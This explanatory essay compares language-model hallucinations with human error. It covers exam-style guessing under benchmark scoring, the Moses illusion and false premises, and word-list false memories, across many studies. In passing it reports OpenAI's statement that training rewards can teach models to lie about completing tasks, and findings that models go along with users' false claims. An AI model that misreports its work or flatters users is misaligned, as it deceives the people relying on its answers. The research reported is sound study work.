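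The same table is also evidence against the stronger claim that leaderboards compel developers to build models that guess, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. In OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations, which seems right. They document how benchmarks score answers, but not how developers weigh those scores against complaints about false answers.

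### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as on an exam paper, and adding such rules to the benchmarks that developers already care about. A model could then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, this cut errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. With a stated rule that took away one point for each error, the technique raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other models too. It also helped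 when errors carried no penalty, but for that case the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

Without this extra check, the four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

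Smaller models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold at 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%. The models were responding to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the threshold in it. With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, they answered slightly more often at the higher threshold.

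The models may have been unable to estimate their own chance of being right, so Moon showed each one an answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond in this test, but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they declined real questions.

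Moving the decision whether to answer outside the model worked better. Moon had each model rate its answer, converted the rating into a probability using questions with known answers, and had ordinary software withhold answers below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, while accuracy on those questions rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. The conversion did not always work on new questions. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, the system answered too many questions from another set and, at the 0.75 threshold, scored worse than it would have by answering none.

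The largest models may behave differently, though they don't follow stated thresholds exactly either. Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. That is too cautious, and it isn't what we would expect from a model with a habit of exam-style guessing.

### Questions about pictures that are not there

Removing something a question depends on gives a cleaner test of guessing, because nobody has to work out what the model knows. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) describes such a test, in which OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI says that the rewards used in training can teach a reasoning model to be overconfident or to lie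 about completing a task, which agrees with the argument that giving no credit for blank answers encourages guessing.

A broader test found much less improvement. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images in 20 fields without supplying any. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing images, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions typical of benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported disease more often than health, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. GPT-5's 9% on charts is therefore weak evidence of how it handles other pictures or other wording.

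Such answers can earn high marks. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays themselves. Using clues in the wording, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

One result doesn't fit the comparison with a student. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. A student already guessing from the wording should do about as well if told the same thing. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image works differently from one told to guess. The instruction may have changed other things too, but the result is a reason not to assume that every unsupported answer is a calculated guess.

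Another possible cause is that training omits the situation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that models that take both images and text don't learn how to respond to a blank or mismatched image if their training examples never include one. The paper reports a training method that eliminated made-up answers about blank images. Some made-up answers remained when the image was of the right kind but the wrong one, such as another patient's scan, and the model also began to decline some questions with usable images.

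The problem persists in more recent tests. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 such models questions with relevant, unrelated or blank images. The models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. A separate program that checked whether the image matched the question cut this to 7.5%. As in Moon's experiment, the check worked without changing the model's own willingness to answer.

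### How often the leading models guess now

The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that penalises errors. It asks difficult factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

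Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Together with its score, this implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. For Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%.

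The hallucination rate alone doesn't show how well a model decides when to answer. When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer, it is right about 87% of the time, so it may be guessing sensibly by the benchmark's own rule. A model can also get a low rate by declining most questions, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. How readily a model should answer depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.2's answers would still earn 43 points per 100 questions if each error lost 3 points, but at 9 points per error they would earn about −29, and giving no answers would score higher.

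Developers' own figures can change with the method of measurement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and later the same day gave 2%. The published rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

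### Would better scoring cure both?

A student and a model can face the same incentive to guess, but it affects them differently. The student reads the marking scheme and decides whether to guess on each question. After the exam, the scheme no longer matters, and inventing a friend's birthday would only embarrass the student. Scoring affects a model mostly before anyone asks it the question, by influencing how developers train it and which version they release. The resulting tendency to answer can persist when answers aren't scored, as in DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday.

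The contrast between students and models is only partial. Overclaiming suggests that people also have a general tendency to claim knowledge, and leading models do adjust somewhat to a stated penalty. Still, a new marking scheme can immediately change how a student answers, as long as the student understands it and can judge the odds. For a model, stating the rule in the prompt is often not enough, and developers may have to build it into training.

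Early attempts to do that have had mixed results. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to answer or decline at two thresholds. It then answered 17% of questions at an untrained threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should have answered fewer at the stricter threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, with the model answering 64% at 0.3 and 27% at 0.5. But when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, the model went back to answering 93% of questions, whereas a student who understood the penalty would still take it into account when asked to write briefly.

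*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success. It attributes earlier failures to training methods that lost the information about the threshold and to rewards on an unstable scale. Under the formula, the penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 but 99 points at 0.99. With a steadier reward and a gradual schedule, the paper's method trained models of several sizes to work with stated thresholds.

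Even a model that always obeyed a confidence threshold would need to be told what the threshold was. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined leaves no category for hedged ones such as "I would guess". A person asked for a birthday can usually tell whether the questioner is filling in a form or making conversation. A model that isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer has to make the same kind of judgement.

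## The Moses question: knowing a fact and failing to use it

People guess on exams when they don't know the answer, but they also make mistakes about things they know. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people usually answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is a type of semantic illusion, in which someone fails to notice a wrong word in a question or statement despite knowing the right one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, describes the Moses illusion as a human bias with clear parallels in models.

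When a model answers wrongly because it lacks a fact, it needs a source, but if it has the fact and failed to use it, a better question may be enough.

### The first experiments

Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the first experiments on the illusion in 1981. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists their results alongside those of later studies. In the first experiment, participants answered a set of questions, four of which contained a wrong word. They answered these four as if the word were correct 52.3% of the time. Erickson and Mattson also tested whether participants knew each fact by asking an open question about it, and excluded the cases where they didn't.

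Because a question may draw attention to the answer and away from the wrong word, participants in the second experiment judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" were true. The illusion rate was lower, but still 26.5%.

The third experiment varied the wrong word. Substitutes chosen for similar meaning fooled people 33.2% of the time, about as often as the original ones (35.8%). Substitutes chosen for similar sound fooled people 13.5% of the time on average, but the rates for the four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%. With so few questions, the averages depend heavily on which words the researchers picked.

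Later studies confirmed that closeness in meaning matters. In a Dutch experiment that Büttner lists, closely related substitutes fooled people 29% of the time and loosely related ones 16%. Sound can matter too. Shafto and MacKay found in 2000 that people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated substitute, 70% of those with one related in meaning, like Moses, and 51% of those with one similar to the right word in both meaning and sound.

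Reading the flawed question can affect the memory that the knowledge check is meant to test. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that overlooking such errors harms later memory, so some people who fail the check may have known the fact beforehand. This seems to make little difference to the results. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, cite an experiment in which excluding participants' answers to questions whose knowledge check they had failed lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

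### Why Moses passes and Nixon does not

The leading account is partial matching. As people read a question, they compare it with what they remember and accept it if the overlap is large enough, without checking every word. *The Moses illusion* points out that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God about water, so readers accept Moses in Noah's place. Richard Nixon has hardly anything in common with Noah, so people notice the mistake when his name is used instead. Partial matching is usually useful, because a question rarely uses the exact words in which the reader learnt the fact.

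Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the evidence against three other explanations:

- People might notice the mistake and politely ignore it. But they find it easier to answer the intended question than to spot the wrong word, which is the opposite of what politeness would predict.
- They might skip over the word. But they spend at least as long reading it when they miss the mistake as when they catch it.
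- They might fail to recall the fact fully. But studying the facts beforehand makes their answers faster and more accurate without helping them catch more mistakes.

The effect of related words directly supports the remaining account, which eliminating its rivals could not prove. Beucler and colleagues add that the match is a matter of degree. Their participants gave a first answer under time pressure while doing a distracting task, then a second with unlimited time. Some people avoided the illusion on the first answer. Those who fell for it were less confident than on sound questions, even when they had almost no time to think.

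Drawing attention to the word that a flawed question gets wrong can make people readier to object without making them much better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. In an experiment by Kamas and colleagues, participants first studied the true facts, sometimes with a word in capitals. They later caught 75% of the flawed questions if they had studied "NOAH took two animals" and 63% if they had studied "Noah took TWO animals". But they also answered fewer sound questions correctly in the first case, 90% compared with 94%. A measure of how well they told the two kinds of question apart, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hardly differed (0.90 and 0.87). The evidence that they became readier to object is modest, because the difference in readiness fell short of statistical significance.

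Pointing out how the two people differ worked better. In another of their experiments, people caught 59% of the flawed questions, up from 47%, when a preceding question stressed a difference between the right word and its substitute.

### Moses questions for models

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 50 Moses-type questions, newly written so that the models could not have memorised them. One question was where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3 answered that they are on the sides of the head, just behind the blowhole. It missed the false premise in 72% of the questions, although it passed a knowledge check on every one. ChatGPT missed it in 16% and GPT-4 in 8%.

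GPT-3 made errors like the human ones and also had the relevant knowledge, but it is less clear whether the mechanism is the same. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the words in a question make related words more probable, which is at least loosely like partial matching. They also suggest that people seldom answer a question by challenging it, so training data contains few examples of this. The second explanation does not depend on how closely Moses resembles Noah. Replacing Moses with Nixon, who resembles Noah less, would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiments compared models and instructions, not close and distant substitutes.

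Telling GPT-3 to "check the question for potential untrue assumptions" raised its share of correct answers from 26% to 58%. All 50 questions were flawed, so GPT-3 may have become better at finding mistakes or just more likely to object to any question.

Tests of newer models use a broader range of false assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, from the mildest, a neutral question about the claim, to the strongest, a demand for an article supporting it, with citations. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to reject 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. For the strongest requests, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. Overall accuracy was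 only 2 to 11 percentage points higher than when the same models answered with little or no reasoning.

These failures differ from the Moses illusion. People miss the error in the Moses question because it asks about the number of animals, whereas a request for an article defending a false claim makes that claim the focus. Models also agreed more often when the user sounded surer, which points to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims and found that the model's reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of them. People who fall for the Moses illusion also show lowered confidence, but the models expressed more doubt as the requests became more insistent, so at least some of them may have been going along with the user rather than missing the error.

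### Repairs that reject sound questions

The usual repair is to have a model list the assumptions in a question and check each one before answering. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this and several other repairs on Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open models, using questions with true assumptions as well as questions with false ones. In almost every setting, the repairs that caught more false assumptions also led models to "correct" more true ones.

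Fact-checking was the weak point. Given four relevant passages about cancer, OLMo-3-7B rejected 93% of false assumptions and 91% of true ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Gemini 3 Flash, given no passages, did much better on simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, rejecting 92% of the false assumptions and 26% of the true ones.

Even that is a poor tradeoff when most questions contain no false assumptions. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found false assumptions in about 13. If each question contained one assumption and Gemini performed at the same rates, it would catch 12 of the 13 false assumptions and wrongly reject about 23 of the 87 true ones. When they weighted their results by this 13%, asking the question without a warning about false assumptions gave the best overall score.

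A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false assumptions may be more common in questions about medicine or law. Their score also weights a needless correction the same as a missed error, which is doubtful when a patient is wrong about a treatment. Still, the pattern is close to what Kamas and colleagues saw in people. Encouraging a person or a model to look for mistakes can make them object more often without making them much better at telling good questions from bad.

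### Rewording the question to find out what a model knows

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues borrowed the term "semantic illusion" for a much wider class of errors. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer given with confidence, and count "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe" as expressed uncertainty. They divide hallucinations by whether the model can produce the right answer when asked differently.

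Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researchers reword the question without adding a hint, for instance as "Which city is Australia's capital?" They also vary the instructions and how randomly the model picks tokens. If the model answers "Canberra" even once, they classify the original error as a semantic illusion. If it never does but at some point says it doesn't know, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. If it gives a confident wrong answer every time, they classify the error as a confabulation.

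The full test used 30 rewordings, but about ten gave nearly the same labels, with agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered trivia questions without a search tool. The table shows how the errors divided and how well the methods based on uncertainty estimates handled them.

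| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, model told only to answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with "I don't know" also offered | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, model told only to answer | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with "I don't know" also offered | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, model told only to answer | 4% | 30% | 0% |
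| Detected errors corrected, with "I don't know" also offered | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The first two rows show that most of the confabulations disappeared once the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", so many of them were probably exam-style guesses that the model could have withheld. However, one admission of ignorance in any version of the question is enough to change the label, so the model may still have guessed most of the time.

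The methods corrected far more illusions than confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they corrected illusions more often. The detection results are less certain because the methods varied widely. Detectors also tended to give their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination under this definition. A detector can therefore seem effective by flagging answers that already express doubt. Signals from inside the model worked best for detecting confabulations, whose wording gives no sign of doubt.

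Kim and colleagues argue that earlier research blurred these differences. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. About 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would fix the error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

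### How much one right answer shows

Testing more rewordings can change a label from confabulation to illusion but not back, because a single right answer permanently classes the error as an illusion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often a model cannot access knowledge. They treat the labels as diagnostic aids rather than fixed properties of a model.

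A right answer can also be luck. If a model knows only that the answer is one of two letters and picks at random, the chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so it will almost always pass the test without knowing which letter is right. For a birthday, the chance in ten tries is only 1 − (364/365)¹⁰, or 2.7%. But the full procedure combines 30 rewordings with three instructions and five settings, which makes 450 tries and raises the chance to 71%. Real answers are not independent random draws, so these figures only illustrate the danger. The researchers checked that the rewordings contain no hints, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

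Their own results suggest that the knowledge was often shaky. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the rewordings correctly (about five out of 30) and Llama 13% (about four). We would hardly say that a person who named Noah in four attempts out of 30 knew whose ark it was. Open trivia questions usually have too many possible answers for luck to explain every success, so an illusion label does show that the model can produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the model knows it.

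The opposite mistake is possible too. Someone who knows about Noah but misses the wrong name in every version of the sentence would count as confabulating under the test. Rewording helps many people notice the wrong name. In a French study from 1988 that Büttner lists, Brédart and Modolo found that people missed it 34.1% of the time in sentences like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark", but only 9.2% in sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark".

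### Two meanings of "confabulation"

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude from the term errors that a model repeats consistently because it learnt them from faulty training data. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, yet the papers' definitions conflict in two of the three cases below.

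| What the model does when asked repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer sometimes and a wrong one at other times | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives a different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use the term "confabulation" differently, and neither group uses it in the clinical sense, but their findings are more consistent. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on the same kind of variation were the best at correcting semantic illusions, many of which Farquhar and colleagues would call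 confabulations.

### Did the psychology predict the repairs?

The distinction between lacking a fact and failing to use it led to a prediction that partly held. Errors that rewording could fix were also easier to fix with other methods, including methods that never reword anything. Kim and colleagues point out that this isn't true by definition, because the methods were given only the original question. But if a model already gets a question right on 13% to 17% of rewordings, asking again will correct some of its errors without any special method, so the 30% correction rate should be compared with the rate from asking again rather than with zero.

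The more specific parallel with the Moses illusion is weaker. The trivia questions in that study contained no planted false word for a model to overlook. The remedies also differ, since studying the facts beforehand doesn't help people notice that "Moses" is wrong, but supplying outside knowledge helped models correct their "illusions". The comparison is imperfect, because the people had to remember what they had studied while the models had the information in front of them. It is still a reason to doubt that the shared name reflects a shared mechanism.

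Research on the Moses illusion was a better guide to fixing the problem of false assumptions. Psychologists have had evidence since 1996 that people who catch more flawed questions may simply be objecting more often, which only a test that includes sound questions can reveal. Wang and colleagues found that many benchmarks for models still contain far more flawed questions than people really ask, and that evaluations often ignore the sound ones. The human experiments also suggest trying a fix on models, which is to ask how Moses differs from Noah before asking about the ark.

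## Remembering a word that was never on the list

People who don't notice the wrong name in the Moses question know the right one but fail to use it. People also remember things that never happened, and psychologists can produce these memories with just a list of related words. Several research groups have given language models the same test. One group also gave it to a program that only measures how close words are in meaning, and the program's errors looked more like people's errors than the models' did.

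### The sleep list

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott test, participants hear "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired", "dream" and ten more words related to sleep, but not "sleep" itself. When they try to recall the list, many include "sleep". Psychologists call the absent word the critical lure. The test is named after James Deese, who used such lists in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived them in 1995.

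Roediger and McDermott used 24 lists of 15 words. Each list was made up of associates of one absent word, the lure, with the strongest associates first. Participants recalled what they could from a list, and later took a recognition test in which they picked out the studied words from a mixture of studied and unstudied ones. They recalled the lure after 55% of the lists, and on the recognition test they accepted lures about as often as words they had heard.

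The size of the effect depends on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists written to produce the error and found large differences in how many people made it.

One of the two main explanations is spreading association, in which each word on the list also activates the words linked to it in memory. "Bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" each activate "sleep" a little, until it is about as active as a word that was on the list. The person must then work out whether the word came from the list or from their own thoughts, which is a problem of source monitoring.

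According to the other explanation, memory for gist, people store a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their meaning. When the verbatim trace is weak, people reconstruct the list from the gist, as Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) explain in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*. "Sleep" fits the gist of the sleep list better than almost any other word.

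Both explanations treat the error as a by-product of something useful. Cao and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci on developmental reversals, in which older children make this kind of error more often than younger ones. This pattern is easier to explain if the error comes from noticing how the words are related than if it is a plain failure of memory.

### Words as points in a space

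An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text as a point in a space. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. Search tools use embeddings to find passages on a topic even when the passage and the query share no words. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two points measured from the origin. It is 1 when the points lie in the same direction and falls as the angle widens.

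A program can take the list test using embeddings alone. It stores the positions of the studied words and accepts a test word as old if the word's similarity to what it has stored reaches a threshold. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose the program has studied "bed" and "dream", and the words lie in the directions shown below.

| Word | Direction | Similarity to the nearest studied word | Similarity to the average of the studied words |
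|---|---|---|---|
| bed (studied) | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| dream (studied) | 60° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| sleep (absent) | 30° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| bicycle (absent) | 110° | 0.64 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.82, the program accepts "sleep" and rejects "bicycle" under either similarity measure. A stricter threshold helps only if the program compares each word with the nearest studied word, in which case a threshold of 0.9 rejects "sleep" and still accepts both studied words. If the program compares each word with the average of the studied words, "sleep" scores higher than the studied words themselves, so any threshold that rejects "sleep" also rejects them.

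### How much the match with people shows

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran Roediger and McDermott's 24 word lists through BGE-large, an embedding model with 1,024 dimensions. With a similarity threshold of 0.82, the model accepted 58.3% of the lures, which are related words that were never on the lists. The researchers compare this with a human rate of about 55% and stress that they tuned nothing to get the match. For the list whose lure is "sleep", the similarity was 0.821 for the lure and 0.672 for unrelated words.

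They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82 because the program then accepted no unrelated words. This criterion doesn't depend on the human rate, but they acknowledge that it is only a convention. Any higher threshold would also have rejected the unrelated words, and "sleep" passed by only 0.001. The paper gives the lure's similarity for four of the lists, and the highest is 0.835, so a threshold of 0.84 would have rejected all four lures. It would still have accepted the studied words on those lists, whose similarity is given as exactly 1. They would have that value if the program compared each word with the nearest studied one.

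The human figure is also a poor comparison because the 55% is how often people recalled the lure unprompted, while the program was given a recognition test, in which people accept lures more often. The 58.3% is 14 of 24 lures, so one lure more or less would have changed the rate by about four percentage points.

In *The Price of Meaning*, the same group (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a second embedding model. BGE-large again accepted 58.3% of the lures, this time using similarity to the average of the list and a threshold of 0.864. MiniLM, a smaller model, accepted 20.8%, or 5 out of 24, at a threshold of 0.82. The researchers attribute the gap to the different thresholds and to BGE-large packing related words more tightly. It seems safe to say that a memory based on similarity will accept lures more readily than unrelated words, but how often it does so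 depends on the model and the threshold, so the agreement with the human rate is probably a coincidence.

*The Price of Meaning* also proves that some false recognition is unavoidable. Suppose the program scores every word against one fixed point, such as the average of the list, and the lure's position is a weighted average of the studied words' positions. Then the lure's score is the same weighted average of the studied words' scores. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so a threshold that accepts every studied word also accepts the lure.

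Real lures are only close to such an average. If every studied word clears the threshold by at least *m*, and the lure lies within a distance *δ* of the average, then

lure's score ≥ threshold + *m* − *δ*

and the program must accept the lure whenever *δ* is smaller than *m*. Ray Barman and colleagues report that this condition holds for all 24 lures. If it held at the threshold they used, though, the program would have accepted all 24 and not 14, so the proof doesn't account for the rate they measured. Nor does it apply to a program that compares each test word with the nearest studied word, since a strict enough threshold can then separate the two.

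### Language models mostly reject the lure

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the test to six openly available language models. They put all the lists in the first message, then asked about one word at a time, and repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. The three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion weights, accepted between 0% and 1.1% of the lures. De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the human error.

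Some smaller models accepted lures, which are related to the listed words but were not on the list. Gemma 2 9B accepted 20.2% of them and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 6.8%, while neither accepted any unrelated absent words. Qwen2 7B accepted 31.7% of the lures, but it also accepted 32.8% of the unrelated words, so it was inclined to say that a word was on the list whether or not it was related. De Langis and colleagues say that people accept 70% of these lures, though a figure in their appendix implies only 37%.

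Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4.1, calling its results highly consistent with the effect in people. The model read 120 words from eight lists and then judged 48 test words. It accepted every studied word, 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Like people, it accepted lures more often than other unstudied words, but the test contained only eight lures for the studied lists, so 11.4% is less than one lure per test. GPT-4.1 also accepted lures far less often than people do, who accept them about as often as studied words. Two smaller models in the same study, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure.

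In *The Price of Meaning*, the language model Qwen2.5-7B also rejected every lure. Ray Barman and colleagues say that it avoided the error by checking the list through explicit reasoning. But their procedure asked "yes or no" and took the first such word in the reply, so it doesn't show that the model reasoned. De Langis and colleagues avoided step-by-step reasoning to keep their test comparable with the human one, and their larger models still rejected almost every lure. The models more likely succeeded because they could match the test word directly against the list in the prompt.

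The models may also have learnt about the test in training, since all three studies used published lists and "sleep" is the test's famous wrong answer. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem in a different experiment, in which GPT-4.1 made many more errors. They gave it 980 statements, each pairing a made-up object with a made-up location, then asked whether particular pairs had appeared. Half of the test pairs were real, and half recombined an object and a location from different statements. The model accepted 16.9% of the recombined pairs when an object or location had appeared in only one statement, and 52.5% when it had appeared in 20. It recognised nearly all the real pairs throughout.

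People show a similar pattern. In a 1983 study by Reder and Ross that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of statements about each item went from one to four. This is better evidence of a likeness between people and models than the lure result, because adding statements about an item makes the error more frequent in both. GPT-4.1 confused the statements even though all 980 were in its prompt, so having the text in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It also did worse as the test went on and the prompt grew longer.

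### What attention rejects and the recurrent state accepts

Newer hybrid language models, such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, make it possible to separate an exact record from a summary within the same system. They combine attention, which most language models rely on, with recurrent layers. Attention stores an entry for every token in the prompt, and each new token can draw on any of those entries. The store grows with the prompt, so long prompts take a lot of memory and computation. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token, so it has to compress what came before.

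In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave a hybrid model a word list, deleted either the attention entries or the recurrent state, and then asked whether a given word was on the list. Each list had eight to ten words associated with a word that was absent, and unrelated lists served as a check. The table gives the share of absent words that each model accepted as being on the list.

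| Model | Attention only, lures | Attention only, unrelated words | Recurrent state only, lures | Recurrent state only, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 20% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 5% | 1% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 60% | 56% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 32% | 11% | 72% | 0% |

With both the recurrent state and attention in place, all six models rejected every lure and every unrelated word. The two parts differed clearly in three of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B. In these, attention alone rejected the lure, while the recurrent state alone accepted it but seldom accepted an unrelated word. The recurrent state therefore seems to preserve the list's topic but not which words were on it.

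The results for the other three models are less clear. Using attention alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of all absent words, related or not. Qwen3.5-27B accepted lures equally often with either part, and with the recurrent state alone it recognised only 48% of the words on the list. The two largest models received less thorough testing than the others, so it is unclear whether the pattern weakens with size.

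A second test used compound words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", Afendulev and colleagues asked about "sunlight". With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such recombinations, compared with 18% or 5% when only one of the two parts had appeared. The recurrent state apparently retains the parts but not how they were paired. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call a memory-conjunction error.

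Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that didn't occur in training, which could itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention entries from one prompt with the recurrent state from another. Each prompt held a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. The answer usually took its content from the prompt that supplied the attention entries and its language from the one that supplied the recurrent state. This supports the view that the two kinds of memory have different functions, but they didn't test the word lists this way, so the result about lures still depends on deletion.

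The experiment also doesn't show that recurrent layers can't hold exact words. Afendulev and colleagues note that models built entirely from such layers keep at least some ability to retrieve specific items. A hybrid model may learn to use its attention layers for retrieval because they do it better.

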